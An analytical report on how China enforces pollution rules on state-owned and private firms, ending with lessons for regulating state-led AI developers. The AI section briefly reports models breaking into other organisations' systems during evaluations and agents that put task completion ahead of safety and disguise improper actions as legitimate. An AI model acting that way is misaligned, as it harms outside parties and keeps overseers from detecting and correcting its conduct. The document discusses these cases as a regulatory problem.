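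The smaller losses at SOEs fit the view that investors expected officials to protect these companies, but there are other possible explanations. SOEs may have been better able to pay for a clean-up, and Xie and Wang note that listed SOEs disclosed more environmental information. Part of the difference could also come from SOEs being larger, because the study examines ownership and size separately. The gap between small and large companies was wider than the gap between private and state-owned ones.

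The inspections may not account for the whole fall in prices. Teams visited only eight provinces in that batch, but over the 31 days around their arrival, companies elsewhere lost 3.9 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent in the inspected provinces. Xie and Wang conclude that investors expected the inspections to spread. This is plausible because Hebei had already had a trial visit, but another event that hurt polluting companies nationwide would produce the same result.

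Xie and Wang also conclude that political connections no longer protected polluters, but their figures do not establish this. Companies with a government official in senior management lost 3.5 per cent over the same 31 days and other companies lost 5.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Xie and Wang also have no comparable figures from before the inspections, so they cannot show that connections had become less useful.

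In 2016 the teams inspected local governments, and SOEs felt the pressure indirectly. Mao, Shi and Li (2025) studied direct inspections of central SOEs in *Does Targeted Environmental Regulation have Governance Effectiveness?*, using data on listed central SOEs from 2018 to 2022. Share prices fell significantly around the announcement of an inspection, most strongly at companies that polluted heavily, used a lot of energy or had no environmental certification. Investors apparently did not assume that a central SOE's status would protect it from a direct inspection.

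Inspected companies went on to invest more in environmental protection and use resources more efficiently. The effect was larger where the parent group had strong control over the listed company or where executives also held posts in the group. This makes sense because the inspectors pressured the group's leaders, who must then get their subsidiaries to act. At ChemChina, by contrast, headquarters did not know about most of its subsidiaries' penalties.

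Investment is a more promising sign than a few weeks of cleaner air, because a company can switch off a scrubber when the inspectors leave but cannot easily recover the money it spent on a new treatment system. Running the system still costs money, though, so a manager could leave it idle. Mao and colleagues' results give some reason to expect lasting improvement at central SOEs, but they are not evidence of lower emissions.

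The study also cannot show whether direct inspections work better on SOEs than on private firms, because it covers only central SOEs. The leadership chose to inspect groups whose business has a large effect on the environment. These may have had the most obvious problems to spend money on, so a central SOE with fewer problems might respond less.

### Factory closures and the cost of fast results

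Pollution was much less likely to return when officials closed or demolished factories than when plants ran their scrubbers for a month. Van der Kamp calls blanket closures and demolitions "blunt force regulation". The overnight shutdown of factories in Linyi in 2015, before the central inspections began, is an example.

Environmental punishment is usually meant to deter polluters, which requires officials to distinguish firms that obey the law from those that break it. Blanket closures ignore that distinction. In *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*, van der Kamp (2023) argues that the closures are a way to make local officials obey central orders, and therefore a sign that the state has weak control over its bureaucracy.

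An earlier article with the same title, *Blunt force regulation and bureaucratic control*, explains that leaders can supervise officials more easily when enforcement involves fewer steps and resources. A superior can confirm that a factory has closed by sending someone to look at it once, but checking that it obeys an emission limit requires accurate readings from every day of the year and trust in whoever collects them. A mayor who wants to prove obedience quickly therefore has a reason to close factories, even if regulating them would cost the city less.

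According to van der Kamp, these measures improved the air in almost all Chinese cities but did immense social and economic harm. Workers lost their jobs and local governments lost revenue. Firms that had obeyed the law could lose their business along with those that had not.

Closing clean and dirty firms alike also removes a reason to comply. Suppose a closure would cost a firm 8 million yuan and pollution controls would cost it 1 million. The controls are worth buying only if

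reduction in the chance of closure × 8 million > 1 million.

To be worth the money, the controls must therefore lower the chance of closure by more than 12.5 percentage points. If officials close every factory in an industrial park regardless of its record, the controls do not lower that chance at all, and the firm is better off not buying them. Relying on blanket closures may therefore lead fewer firms to invest in cleaning up, which leaves the government more dependent on closures.

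Large state power companies seem to have faced little danger of permanent closure. Only six of the 973 power plants in Karplus and Wu's draft closed permanently after an inspection, and the draft does not identify their owners. Cities need electricity, so officials had a good reason to spare power plants whoever owned them. But this left small private factories more exposed to lasting punishment, while power plants could clean up for a month and then go back to polluting.

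The inspection office has tried to stop officials from using closures to impress its teams. In an October 2026 letter to the ministries and provinces in the latest batch, summarised in Chinese by Xinhua, it forbade emergency stoppages meant to satisfy inspectors, such as "close everything" and "stop first, talk later". Those responsible for corrections must have enough time, and no level of government may add stricter demands or shorter deadlines when passing the order down. The office said it would deal with every blanket closure its teams found.

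The ban addresses a real problem, but it leaves local officials under conflicting pressures. They must show progress while the inspectors are present, but proper corrections can take years. Mayors may now be punished for closing too many factories as well as for closing too few. Their safest choice may be a temporary clean-up like those that faded after the first round.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by judging officials on results several months after a visit. They could also check smokestack and air readings for signs that plants had switched off their equipment. The ministry already receives much of this data, so it mainly needs to be willing to punish plants that relapse, including those that outrank the city government.

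The latest batch is a limited test of the ban on blanket closures, because its two inspections, each a month long, covered ministries rather than industrial provinces. On 16 November 2026 the environment ministry announced that the inspections had ended and repeated its opposition to blanket closures. By 15 November the two teams had passed on 382 complaints, of which 249 were fully or partly resolved. The ministry's statement gives no figure for blanket closures, so it does not show whether officials obeyed the ban.

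## Tests of sensors, public complaints and executive liability

A manager who switches off a scrubber after an inspection expects either that nobody will notice or that nobody will act. Permanent measures can change those expectations for longer than a month-long inspection can. China has automated its air monitors, put large polluters under central supervision, let residents complain about plants that break pollution limits, and made SOE executives liable for life for their decisions. Researchers have tested all four measures, one of them with a randomised experiment.

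### Automatic air monitors

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to the central government, which judged them on those figures. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), a podcast with the economist Guojun He, discusses how such incentives can lead officials to cheat. Until about 2012, cities counted "blue sky days", when pollution stayed below a cutoff. ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a discussant's slides on a newer study, cites earlier evidence that cities manipulated readings near that cutoff. Between 2013 and 2015, the government built a network of about 1,500 automatic stations in 367 cities.

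*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported PM10 just before and just after monitoring became automatic. The reported level immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed there. If the new readings were accurate, a city with a true concentration of 135 had been reporting 100, hiding about a quarter of its pollution.

The study combines 654 regression discontinuity comparisons, and cities automated their monitoring on different dates, so a change in the weather on one day cannot explain the result, although it might in the studies of inspectors' arrival dates. Some of the increase could come from better equipment rather than more honest reporting. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more pollution to hide. They also found more in poorer cities, which may have had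 both stronger reasons to cheat and worse instruments.

Automatic monitors make it harder for a mayor to hide a city's pollution, but they do not stop the mayor from protecting a particular factory. A city's reading combines emissions from many sources, so the mayor can improve it by closing small private workshops while leaving a state steelworks alone. Officials also enforce the rules more strictly in the places that monitors cover, as Guojun He and colleagues found along rivers.

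Automation does not permanently end manipulation, so automatic equipment still needs an independent operator. A study discussed in ABFER's slides found that collusive ties with monitors formed after a later reform, and traced a path from procurement to under-reporting.

### Central supervision of individual firms

The National Specially Monitored Firms programme addressed the problem of identifying polluters by putting individual firms under central supervision. Zhang, Chen and Guo (2018), in *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?*, used a regression discontinuity design and found that this supervision significantly reduced firms' organic water pollution (COD).

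The estimate is most reliable for firms near the programme's qualifying cutoff, and a huge state refinery might respond differently. The data also rely heavily on firms' own reports, so some supervised firms may have reported less pollution without discharging less.

Continuous monitoring now covers far more plants. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024) that by January 2020 automatic equipment sent hourly readings from 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75 per cent of China's industrial emissions. The environment ministry publishes the list of monitored plants and includes any plant whose emissions pass a threshold, so a local government cannot quietly leave out a favoured SOE.

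Even so, more than a third of these plants broke a limit in 2019. Local bureaus and the public could see the violations in real time, so a lack of information does not explain why they continued. A bureau has to confirm a violation on site before it can punish the firm, and it can choose how hard to pursue the case.

### A randomised test of complaints

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints would make bureaus act on violations they could already see. From 6 May to 31 December 2020, they ran a nationwide experiment on all 24,620 plants, which they randomly divided into groups.

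| Group | Share of plants | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1/7 | No complaint from the researchers' volunteers |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | A volunteer contacted the bureau by direct message, official website or hotline, or telephoned the firm |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | A volunteer posted on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau |

Some plants in the private group triggered calls to both the bureau and the firm. The private and public complaints had essentially the same content and differed mainly in whether other people could see them.

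An algorithm flagged apparent violations each day. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant belonged to then removed false alarms, such as high readings after production had stopped. This reduced the total from 12,596 to 5,366. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints and received 1,161 formal replies. They did not report violations by control plants or repeat violations within a week.

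The next table uses Buntaine and colleagues' estimates to show the average effects.

| | Control | Private complaint | Public complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in violation on a given day, per 1,000 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration compared with control | – | −4% | −12% |
| COD concentration compared with control | – | −1% | −4% |

Public complaints reduced violations by about 62 per cent and private ones by 24 per cent. The effects of private complaints on concentrations could be due to chance, and the effect of public complaints on COD is only weakly significant. These figures are averages across all plants in each group, including the many that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint.

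The 62 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. In the eight weeks before the experiment, plants in the public group had about a quarter more violations than control plants. That gap could easily be due to chance, and because the estimate compares each plant's record before and after the experiment began, some of the fall may be a return to normal. The sulphur dioxide result does not have this problem, because the public group started with slightly lower concentrations than the control group.

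Plants in the public group often cut their emissions to less than 40 per cent of the limit. During visits, the researchers saw that nearly all large polluters already had the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Managers could therefore make large cuts quickly, as they did when the central inspectors came.

### Why public complaints worked better

Local regulators told Buntaine and colleagues that politicians wanted them to avoid harming production and jobs, but that a protest over pollution could end their careers. A public complaint raises the risk of a protest. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

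To test whether visibility mattered, researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the complaints posted on Weibo. The chance of a reply rose by 6 percentage points from about 16 per cent, and documented site inspections or audits rose by more than 60 per cent. Officials were responding to the appearance of public anger, since the extra likes and shares came from accounts that the company ran. A competitor could use the same method to draw officials' attention to a firm.

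Threatening to take a complaint to a higher level of government made no measurable difference. This is consistent with the experiment's setting, where the ministry's system already recorded complaints made through its hotline and website. Bureau heads in the last three years of their five-year terms, who were closer to a possible promotion, responded more to public complaints than those who had just started.

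To check whether bureaus responded to complaints by neglecting other plants, the researchers assigned 95 per cent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Control plants did not break the limits significantly more often in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5 per cent lower in those cities, although this result is weakly significant. The air monitors are separate from the plants' own equipment, so this difference suggests that falsified readings do not explain the whole improvement.

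### Whether state-owned plants responded

Buntaine and colleagues also compared firms by ownership, counting a firm as an SOE if the government was its majority shareholder. They did not separate central SOEs from local ones. The table shows the estimated effects of public complaints.

| | SOEs | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Sulphur dioxide (mg per cubic metre) | +5.0 | −19.4 |
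| COD (mg per litre) | −0.4 | −2.3 |

SOEs appear to have cut violations by twice as much as other firms, but their average sulphur dioxide concentration rose slightly and their COD concentration barely fell. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in violations runs from SOEs improving about 1.5 points more than other firms to about 0.5 points less. The experiment is strong evidence that public complaints work on average, but it doesn't show whether they work on SOEs.

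Public complaints cost little. A volunteer needed less than five minutes to file one, and the researchers estimate that complaining publicly about every violation in China would cost about 170,000 yuan in labour, less than twice the fine Sinopec's subsidiary paid in Anqing.

The benefit might shrink if complaints became routine, because a bureau that received thousands of them might stop treating each as a sign of unrest. The effect grew in the experiment's early months and then levelled off, but eight months is too short to show the effect over several years. The method also depends on the government continuing to publish plant readings and tolerate public criticism.

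### Lifetime liability for executives

In 2016 the State Council's General Office told governments at every level to set up a system by 2020 for punishing executives responsible for "irregular operations and investments" at SOEs. Executives remain liable for major decisions after they leave their posts. Punishments range from public criticism and pay cuts to dismissal and bans from the industry.

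Executives who no longer expect a promotion still have a reputation and money to lose, so liability that continues after retirement gives them a reason to care about the rules.

The system's main purpose is to prevent losses of state assets. It covers nine areas, including procurement, risk management and the handling of money. Pollution presumably matters most under it when it leads to fines, lawsuits or closures that cost the firm money.

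Liu, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China*, tested whether the system reduced violations at listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021. They used a difference-in-differences design based on when each government adopted the system. By 2017, 17 provinces and 23 cities had adopted it, and by 2021 all 31 provinces and 135 cities had. The study treats all central SOEs as covered from 2018 and excludes provincial SOEs in Zhejiang and city-owned SOEs in Shijiazhuang, whose governments had introduced earlier versions.

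On average, 4.8 per cent of companies had a recorded violation in a given year. Liu and colleagues estimate that the liability system lowered the chance of a violation by 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 60 per cent of that average. They also found better internal controls, more green investment and about 10 per cent more green patent applications.

### Problems with the liability estimate

The comparison group is unclear, but it probably includes many private companies that the system never covered. Only 17 per cent of the observations come from firms already covered. If every company in the sample were state-owned, the share would probably be much higher, because central SOEs were covered for four of the nine years.

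If so, the estimate could reflect anything else that changed at SOEs but not at private firms. The ministry began inspecting central SOEs directly in 2019, the same year SASAC issued new rating rules for their managers. Governments also chose when to adopt, and those that adopted early may have been tightening control over their firms in other ways. Liu and colleagues do not examine why some adopted earlier than others.

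The timing of the change raises another doubt. Liu and colleagues compared each year with the year before adoption. The right-hand column below shows their results recalculated against the earliest period. The figures are percentage-point differences in the chance of a recorded violation.

| Period | Compared with the year before adoption | Compared with three or more years before |
|---|---|---|
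| Three or more years before | −3.7 | 0 |
| Two years before | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| Year before | 0 | +3.7 |
| Year of adoption | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| One year after | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Two years after | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Three or more years after | −7.6 | −4.0 |

Violations were unusually common in the year before adoption, so most of the immediate fall looks like a return to the earlier level. For central SOEs, that year was 2017, when environmental penalties peaked nationally. The study adjusts for changes that affected all companies equally, but not for a rise and fall that was larger among SOEs.

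The earlier differences provide little support for parallel trends because they are almost as large as the estimated effect in the first year after adoption. Liu and colleagues take them as support because they are not statistically significant. The further fall after three years is better evidence that the system had an effect.

The other checks give mixed results. One method designed for staggered policies gives a fall of 12.5 percentage points in the violation rate. The overall average rate is only 4.8 per cent, too low to fall that far, so either the 1,921 observations it used had a much higher rate or the estimate is unreliable. A logit model suggests that the odds of a violation fell by about 60 per cent, but it uses only 1,191 of the 6,718 observations.

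### Fewer violations or fewer records

Liu and colleagues count a company as violating the law in a given year if the authorities punished it. Their result therefore shows fewer punishments, which could mean that companies polluted less, hid more of their pollution, or persuaded bureaus to drop cases. A liability system could cause all three because it gives executives a personal reason to avoid recorded violations.

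The effect was concentrated in regions with weaker legal institutions, where the chance of a recorded violation fell by 4.8 percentage points. Elsewhere the estimate was almost zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that liability made up for weak courts. But executives in those regions may have found it easier to persuade officials to drop cases, which would produce the same pattern.

The rise in green investment and patents suggests that some companies changed their behaviour. But the investment result is based on only 1,222 observations, and a company can file a patent without making its plants cleaner. The study has no emissions data, so its evidence of better compliance is only suggestive, and weaker than its evidence of fewer punishments.

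### What each measure depends on

All of these measures need someone to detect a violation and someone to act on it, but they rely on different people.

| Measure | Does the harm need to be measurable? | Who observes it? | Who must be willing to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic city monitors | Yes | Station operators independent of the city | Superiors who judge local leaders |
| Central supervision of firms | Yes, to set and check limits | Central regulators | Local bureaus under central pressure |
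| Public complaints | Yes, if they rely on published readings | Residents and campaign groups | Local bureaus that fear unrest |
| Executive liability | No, but someone must establish a violation | Bureaus, auditors or the firm's owner | The state body that owns the firm |

Measurement alone did not stop plants from breaking their limits in 2019. Executive liability is not enough on its own either, because an owner cannot punish a manager for a violation it doesn't know about, and ChemChina's headquarters never learned of most of its subsidiaries' penalties.

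Suppose a manager could earn an extra 50,000 yuan in bonuses by cutting spending on pollution control, but would lose 2 million yuan if held personally liable. If the chance of a recorded violation is 5 per cent and the owner acts on one record in ten, the expected cost is

0.05 × 0.10 × 2 million = 10,000 yuan.

The manager gains by polluting, but if monitors and complaints raise the chance that the pollution is recorded to 50 per cent, the manager's expected cost becomes 100,000 yuan and complying is the better choice. If the owner never punishes anyone, the expected cost is zero however good the monitoring is.

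Harsher liability also gives managers more reason to hide violations. Keeping a violation off the record after an inspector has found it saves this manager an expected 200,000 yuan. If the owner acted on six records in ten, the expected saving would be 1.2 million yuan. Strengthening liability is therefore safer when managers and local officials cannot control the evidence.

Public complaints have an advantage when a firm's owner does not want to punish it, because they give the local bureau a reason to act without waiting for SASAC. But they work only if the bureau has some power over the firm. District officials in Shanxi could not get State Grid's subsidiaries to save energy, and they might have struggled however many people complained. The reform studied in *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* moved control of bureaus from counties to cities, which helps with county-owned firms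 but not with a central SOE that outranks both.

Some harms are also hard for automatic equipment to detect. The plant monitors track COD, ammonia nitrogen and the main air pollutants. They would not have detected that Daye had never built the drainage ditch around its tailings pond beside the Yangtze. An inspector had to compare the site with the 2012 environmental assessment to find that.

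## Enforcing safety rules on state-led AI in China

Many of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are also hard to detect with automatic equipment. China's regulators must enforce safety rules on AI developers that the state owns, directs or funds. Little research examines how they do this, so lessons drawn from pollution enforcement are inferences. Their usefulness depends partly on how much of China's AI the state controls.

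### Who builds the models

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry where developers must file AI models before offering them to the public. Private companies dominated filings throughout 2023 to November 2025. Among state-owned firms, China Mobile had filed three models, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven.

Most of the leading private companies have some state money. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces the shareholders of five independent developers as of August 2026. The percentages are for each developer's Chinese operating company, except for MiniMax and Zhipu, where they are for the listed company.

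| Developer | Who controls it | State stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, with 81.6% | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, spread across 18 government bodies |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Unclear until it files a new share register | Shanghai state investors, shares not yet known |
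| MiniMax | Founder, through extra voting rights | None listed |

Moonshot has 18 government shareholders, but none appears on its share register because they all invested through funds or partnerships. The state's stake in DeepSeek is tiny, but it is reportedly the only outside stake with a vote. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. A private firm with that expectation has something like an SOE's soft budget constraint.

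Central SOEs also build models, mostly for industry. A SASAC official told Beijing News in September 2026 that they had developed two general-purpose models, Xingchen and Jiutian, and more than 100 specialised ones. China Mobile alone has over 50 industry models, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). The company has only three registry entries, which suggests that many SOE models are never registered, although the two counts come from different dates.

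State-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI, make up a smaller group. Qian found that some build general-purpose models, but more build tools for a single field.

The state's share of funding is probably much larger than its share of ownership. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* cites a Bank of America projection that government would supply up to 400 billion yuan of China's 600 to 700 billion yuan in spending on AI equipment and buildings in 2025. That would be more than half, but the figure is second-hand, and government and company spending are hard to separate.

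The state also directs private developers without owning them. An essay on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, compares AI with electric vehicles, batteries and solar power. In all four, private firms compete fiercely while the government sets the direction, coordinates standards and helps firms find buyers. The pollution record of central SOEs is therefore most relevant to the telecom operators. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, a better comparison is a large private factory that local officials want to keep.

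### The rules and their gaps

China has several binding AI rules but no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency, the NDRC, said it was speeding up work on one, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The agency promised safety standards covering a model's whole life cycle, transition periods, and "sandboxes" in which firms can experiment under supervision.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most existing rules. The table draws on *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) and other accounts of the rules. MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

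| Rules on | In force from | Main regulators | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC and three others | File the algorithm |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | Control and label fake images, voices and video |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | CAC and six others | Pass a security assessment before public release |
| Labelling | September 2025 | CAC and others | Mark AI-generated content |
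| Ethics review | March 2026 | MIIT, the science ministry and eight others | Review risky research and development |
| AI companions | July 2026 | CAC and four others | Protect users, especially children |

The generative AI rules apply to both state and private firms, but only when the firms serve the public. Article 2, quoted in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, exempts research, development and use by companies and institutions that do not offer the result to the public. A central SOE that runs a model inside its own network does not have to file under these rules, and neither does a laboratory that never releases its model.

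The AI ethics review measures fill part of this gap because they cover research. An organisation that does risky AI work must set up its own ethics committee, which normally has 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes. The committee's checks include whether users can control the system and intervene in what it does. The committee must review approved projects again at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

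Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, lists three kinds:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models that can mobilise or guide public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

Most organisations apply to their province for the expert review, but central SOEs apply directly to a national government department, which the measures do not name. A project can skip the expert review if it is already subject to filing or approval under another AI rule that includes ethics requirements.

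It is less clear whether the rules cover military work. The military's science and technology commission helped issue the 2023 general ethics review measures, which the AI version builds on. But Article 3 of the 2023 measures leaves national security and state secrets to other laws, and Qian notes that military research falls outside the registry.

Even where the rules apply, they don't cover some risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no binding Chinese instrument yet covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just produce text or images. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT have issued joint opinions on agents, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), but these are only guidance. The ethics review is also new, and in May 2026 MIIT was only starting to pilot it in some provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review,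 services* (2026).

### Penalties so far

The sanctions in the generative AI rules are mild. Under Article 21, reproduced in *The Law of Stop* (2026), regulators apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

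Regulators do use these powers. In April 2026 they warned three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, ordered them to make corrections, and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The CAC began a wider campaign the same month. The first results, announced on 6 July, involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax's parent company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026).

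There appears to be no public record of a penalty against a central SOE or state laboratory under any of the AI rules. This is weak evidence of leniency, because of the same base-rate problem as in the 2016 shutdown orders. China Mobile, China Telecom and Inspur accounted for 15 of the 748 generative AI services that the China Internet Network Information Center counted as filed by December 2025, or about 2 per cent. If the CAC had picked five filings at random, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance that none came from these three companies.

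The published cases also mostly concern content and labelling. They show that the CAC will act against some of China's most important technology companies, but they don't show whether it would stop one of them from releasing a dangerous model.

### The argument from pollution

The case for expecting weak enforcement has four premises:

1. The state, as owner, wants output more than it wants compliance.
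2. The regulator lacks the rank to overrule the developer.
3. The harm is hidden, so violations rarely reach the record.
4. Campaigns raise compliance for a while, and then it falls back.

If all four hold for AI, state developers will cut corners on safety whenever it is costly, and regulators will not reliably stop them.

### What the owner wants

The first premise fits central SOEs well. In September 2026 SASAC set out a 2026–2030 plan for these firms to raise strategic emerging industries' share of their industrial output by 5 percentage points. The firms also planned to invest about 2 trillion yuan in 2026 in six kinds of infrastructure, including computing networks, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026). It is easy to judge a manager on investment and market share. SASAC has also promised to balance development with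 security, but it is not clear whether a manager would lose points for an unsafe AI model.

This resembles central protectionism, except that SASAC helped write AI policy, whereas it had no part in writing pollution law. It joined MIIT, the CAC and five other agencies in issuing the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The agencies that regulate AI have therefore committed to the same growth targets as SASAC, the owner of the state firms.

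Local governments also want output. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. The reward gives the district a stake in each model's approval, but it also pays developers to enter the registry, where regulators can see them, while polluting factories had no such incentive to report themselves.

Private developers have also put pressure on regulators. Regulators softened their 2023 proposals for generative AI after industry objected, according to the defence and foreign policy website War on the Rocks. As with pollution, a developer's importance to the economy may matter as much as who owns it.

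The analyst Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI used widely across the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. This may give SOEs less reason to race to build the most capable models, but more reason to install ordinary ones quickly in power grids, factories and hospitals.

### Whether the regulators have the rank

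Rank is a smaller problem for enforcing AI rules than it was for enforcing pollution rules. County and city bureaus did most pollution enforcement, but national bodies lead on AI. MIIT, the science ministry and the NDRC have full ministerial rank. The CAC probably does too, since it is also the office of the Party's central cyberspace commission. If the heads of the telecom operators hold vice-ministerial rank, as the heads of other large central SOEs do, all these regulators outrank them.

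The ethics measures seem designed to avoid the old difficulty of local regulators refusing central SOEs, because they send these companies to a national department instead of the provinces. That department will find it easier to refuse them than a district office in Shanxi did with State Grid.

In AI, the problem is a conflict of interest rather than rank. MIIT leads both the ethics rules and the drive to put AI into factories, and state laboratories help write the standards that developers follow. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation, reports that the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs a new group on AI safety standards. He knows the subject well and has used the post to call for work on the risks of advanced AI. But his laboratory also builds models, so he is helping to write standards for his own institution.

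### Why harm could stay hidden

A monitor can report every hour whether a scrubber is on, but no instrument reports whether an AI model is safe. Developers and regulators have to test the model, and a test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

Dangerous behaviour can also be very rare. 凤凰网 reports that the American developer Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a regulator who ran 1,000 similar tests would have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing even one break-in.

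At power plants, only the managers could falsify the evidence, but an AI model may also hide what it is doing. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes Chinese research in which agents put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguised improper actions as legitimate ones.

The registry does little to help enforcement. It tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and most updates never appear. It also relies on developers to assess themselves, much as pollution data came from firms' own reports.

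Outside tests can make up for some of this. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test them. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests such models, and its archive of briefs shows that in August 2026 it reported a severalfold rise in its risk scores as several models crossed a key threshold. These tests resemble the satellite checks on power plants because the developer does not control the result. But outsiders cannot run them on a model that an SOE keeps on its own servers.

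The government had begun work on its own AI safety benchmark by July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, already invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If registration stays voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can avoid the evaluations.

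### Whether campaigns would fade

The CAC's 2026 campaign looks like the campaign-style enforcement that cut sulphur dioxide for a few months. Nobody has published measurements of how AI developers behaved after the CAC's campaign, so there is no evidence yet that they returned to their earlier practices.

Developers could easily slip back into noncompliance, though. Safety filters use computing power and sometimes block customers' requests, so a developer can save money by relaxing them, as a plant manager could by switching off a scrubber. A developer could also pass a review with one version of a model and then replace it with another. The ethics measures require a new review if the risks change greatly, and a follow-up at least every six months for projects that need expert review. But the new review depends on the developer reporting the change, and the developer's own committee or a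 service centre it has hired does the follow-up.

The first and third premises therefore hold fairly well for state-owned developers. The second is weak at the national level, and the fourth is plausible but untested.

### What makes AI harder to regulate

Some of the harm from AI could be permanent, because a developer cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a river can recover after a factory stops discharging into it. China's daily fines depend on a second inspection, which makes little sense if the first violation could be a disaster.

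Regulators also have little personal reason to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example of Fisman and Wang's model, cutting the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the most a regulator would spend on an inspection from 190,000 yuan to about 2,000. The career damage would have to be worth about 25 million yuan, instead of 1 million, before a 50,000-yuan inspection was worth it to the regulator, even if the public would gladly pay for it.

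Secrecy is another obstacle. Residents can smell a foul pond, and volunteers can read plants' emissions online. The public cannot observe a model inside a state company or a military laboratory in the same way, so people would rarely make the kind of complaints that worked well against polluters.

The hardest problem may be that the central government itself sponsors AI projects. Environmental inspections worked against mayors because the inspectors answered to central leaders who wanted cleaner air and had little stake in any one factory. If those leaders have made a particular AI project a national priority, no higher body can send inspectors to question it. Coal mines had a similar problem at the provincial level, when the provinces that taxed the mines also supervised them.

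It is unclear how much China's leaders worry about the most serious AI risks. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, describes Xi's speech at the conference as his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically. But its contributors note that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. They could not tell whether leaders were concerned that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend.

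### What makes AI easier to regulate

AI regulators have far fewer sites to watch than environmental regulators do. About ten companies lead in building the most capable models, counting WireScreen's five and the large platforms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Training these models takes a great deal of computing power, and China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 24,620 industrial plants under automatic monitoring. A single team could visit every cluster within a year. It could check who was using the chips and for how long, but not whether the resulting model was safe.

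The state can also withhold computing power. A regulator could order a data centre to cut off a private developer, much as a court froze PetroChina's bank accounts. This would work less well against a telecom operator that owns the data centre.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is unusually strong and already requires AI developers to seek approval before a public release. *AI Policy in China* includes a suggestion that regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to the assessments developers already file. That would be quicker than building a new system. But the CAC gained its experience by policing speech and may not know how to test an autonomous agent.

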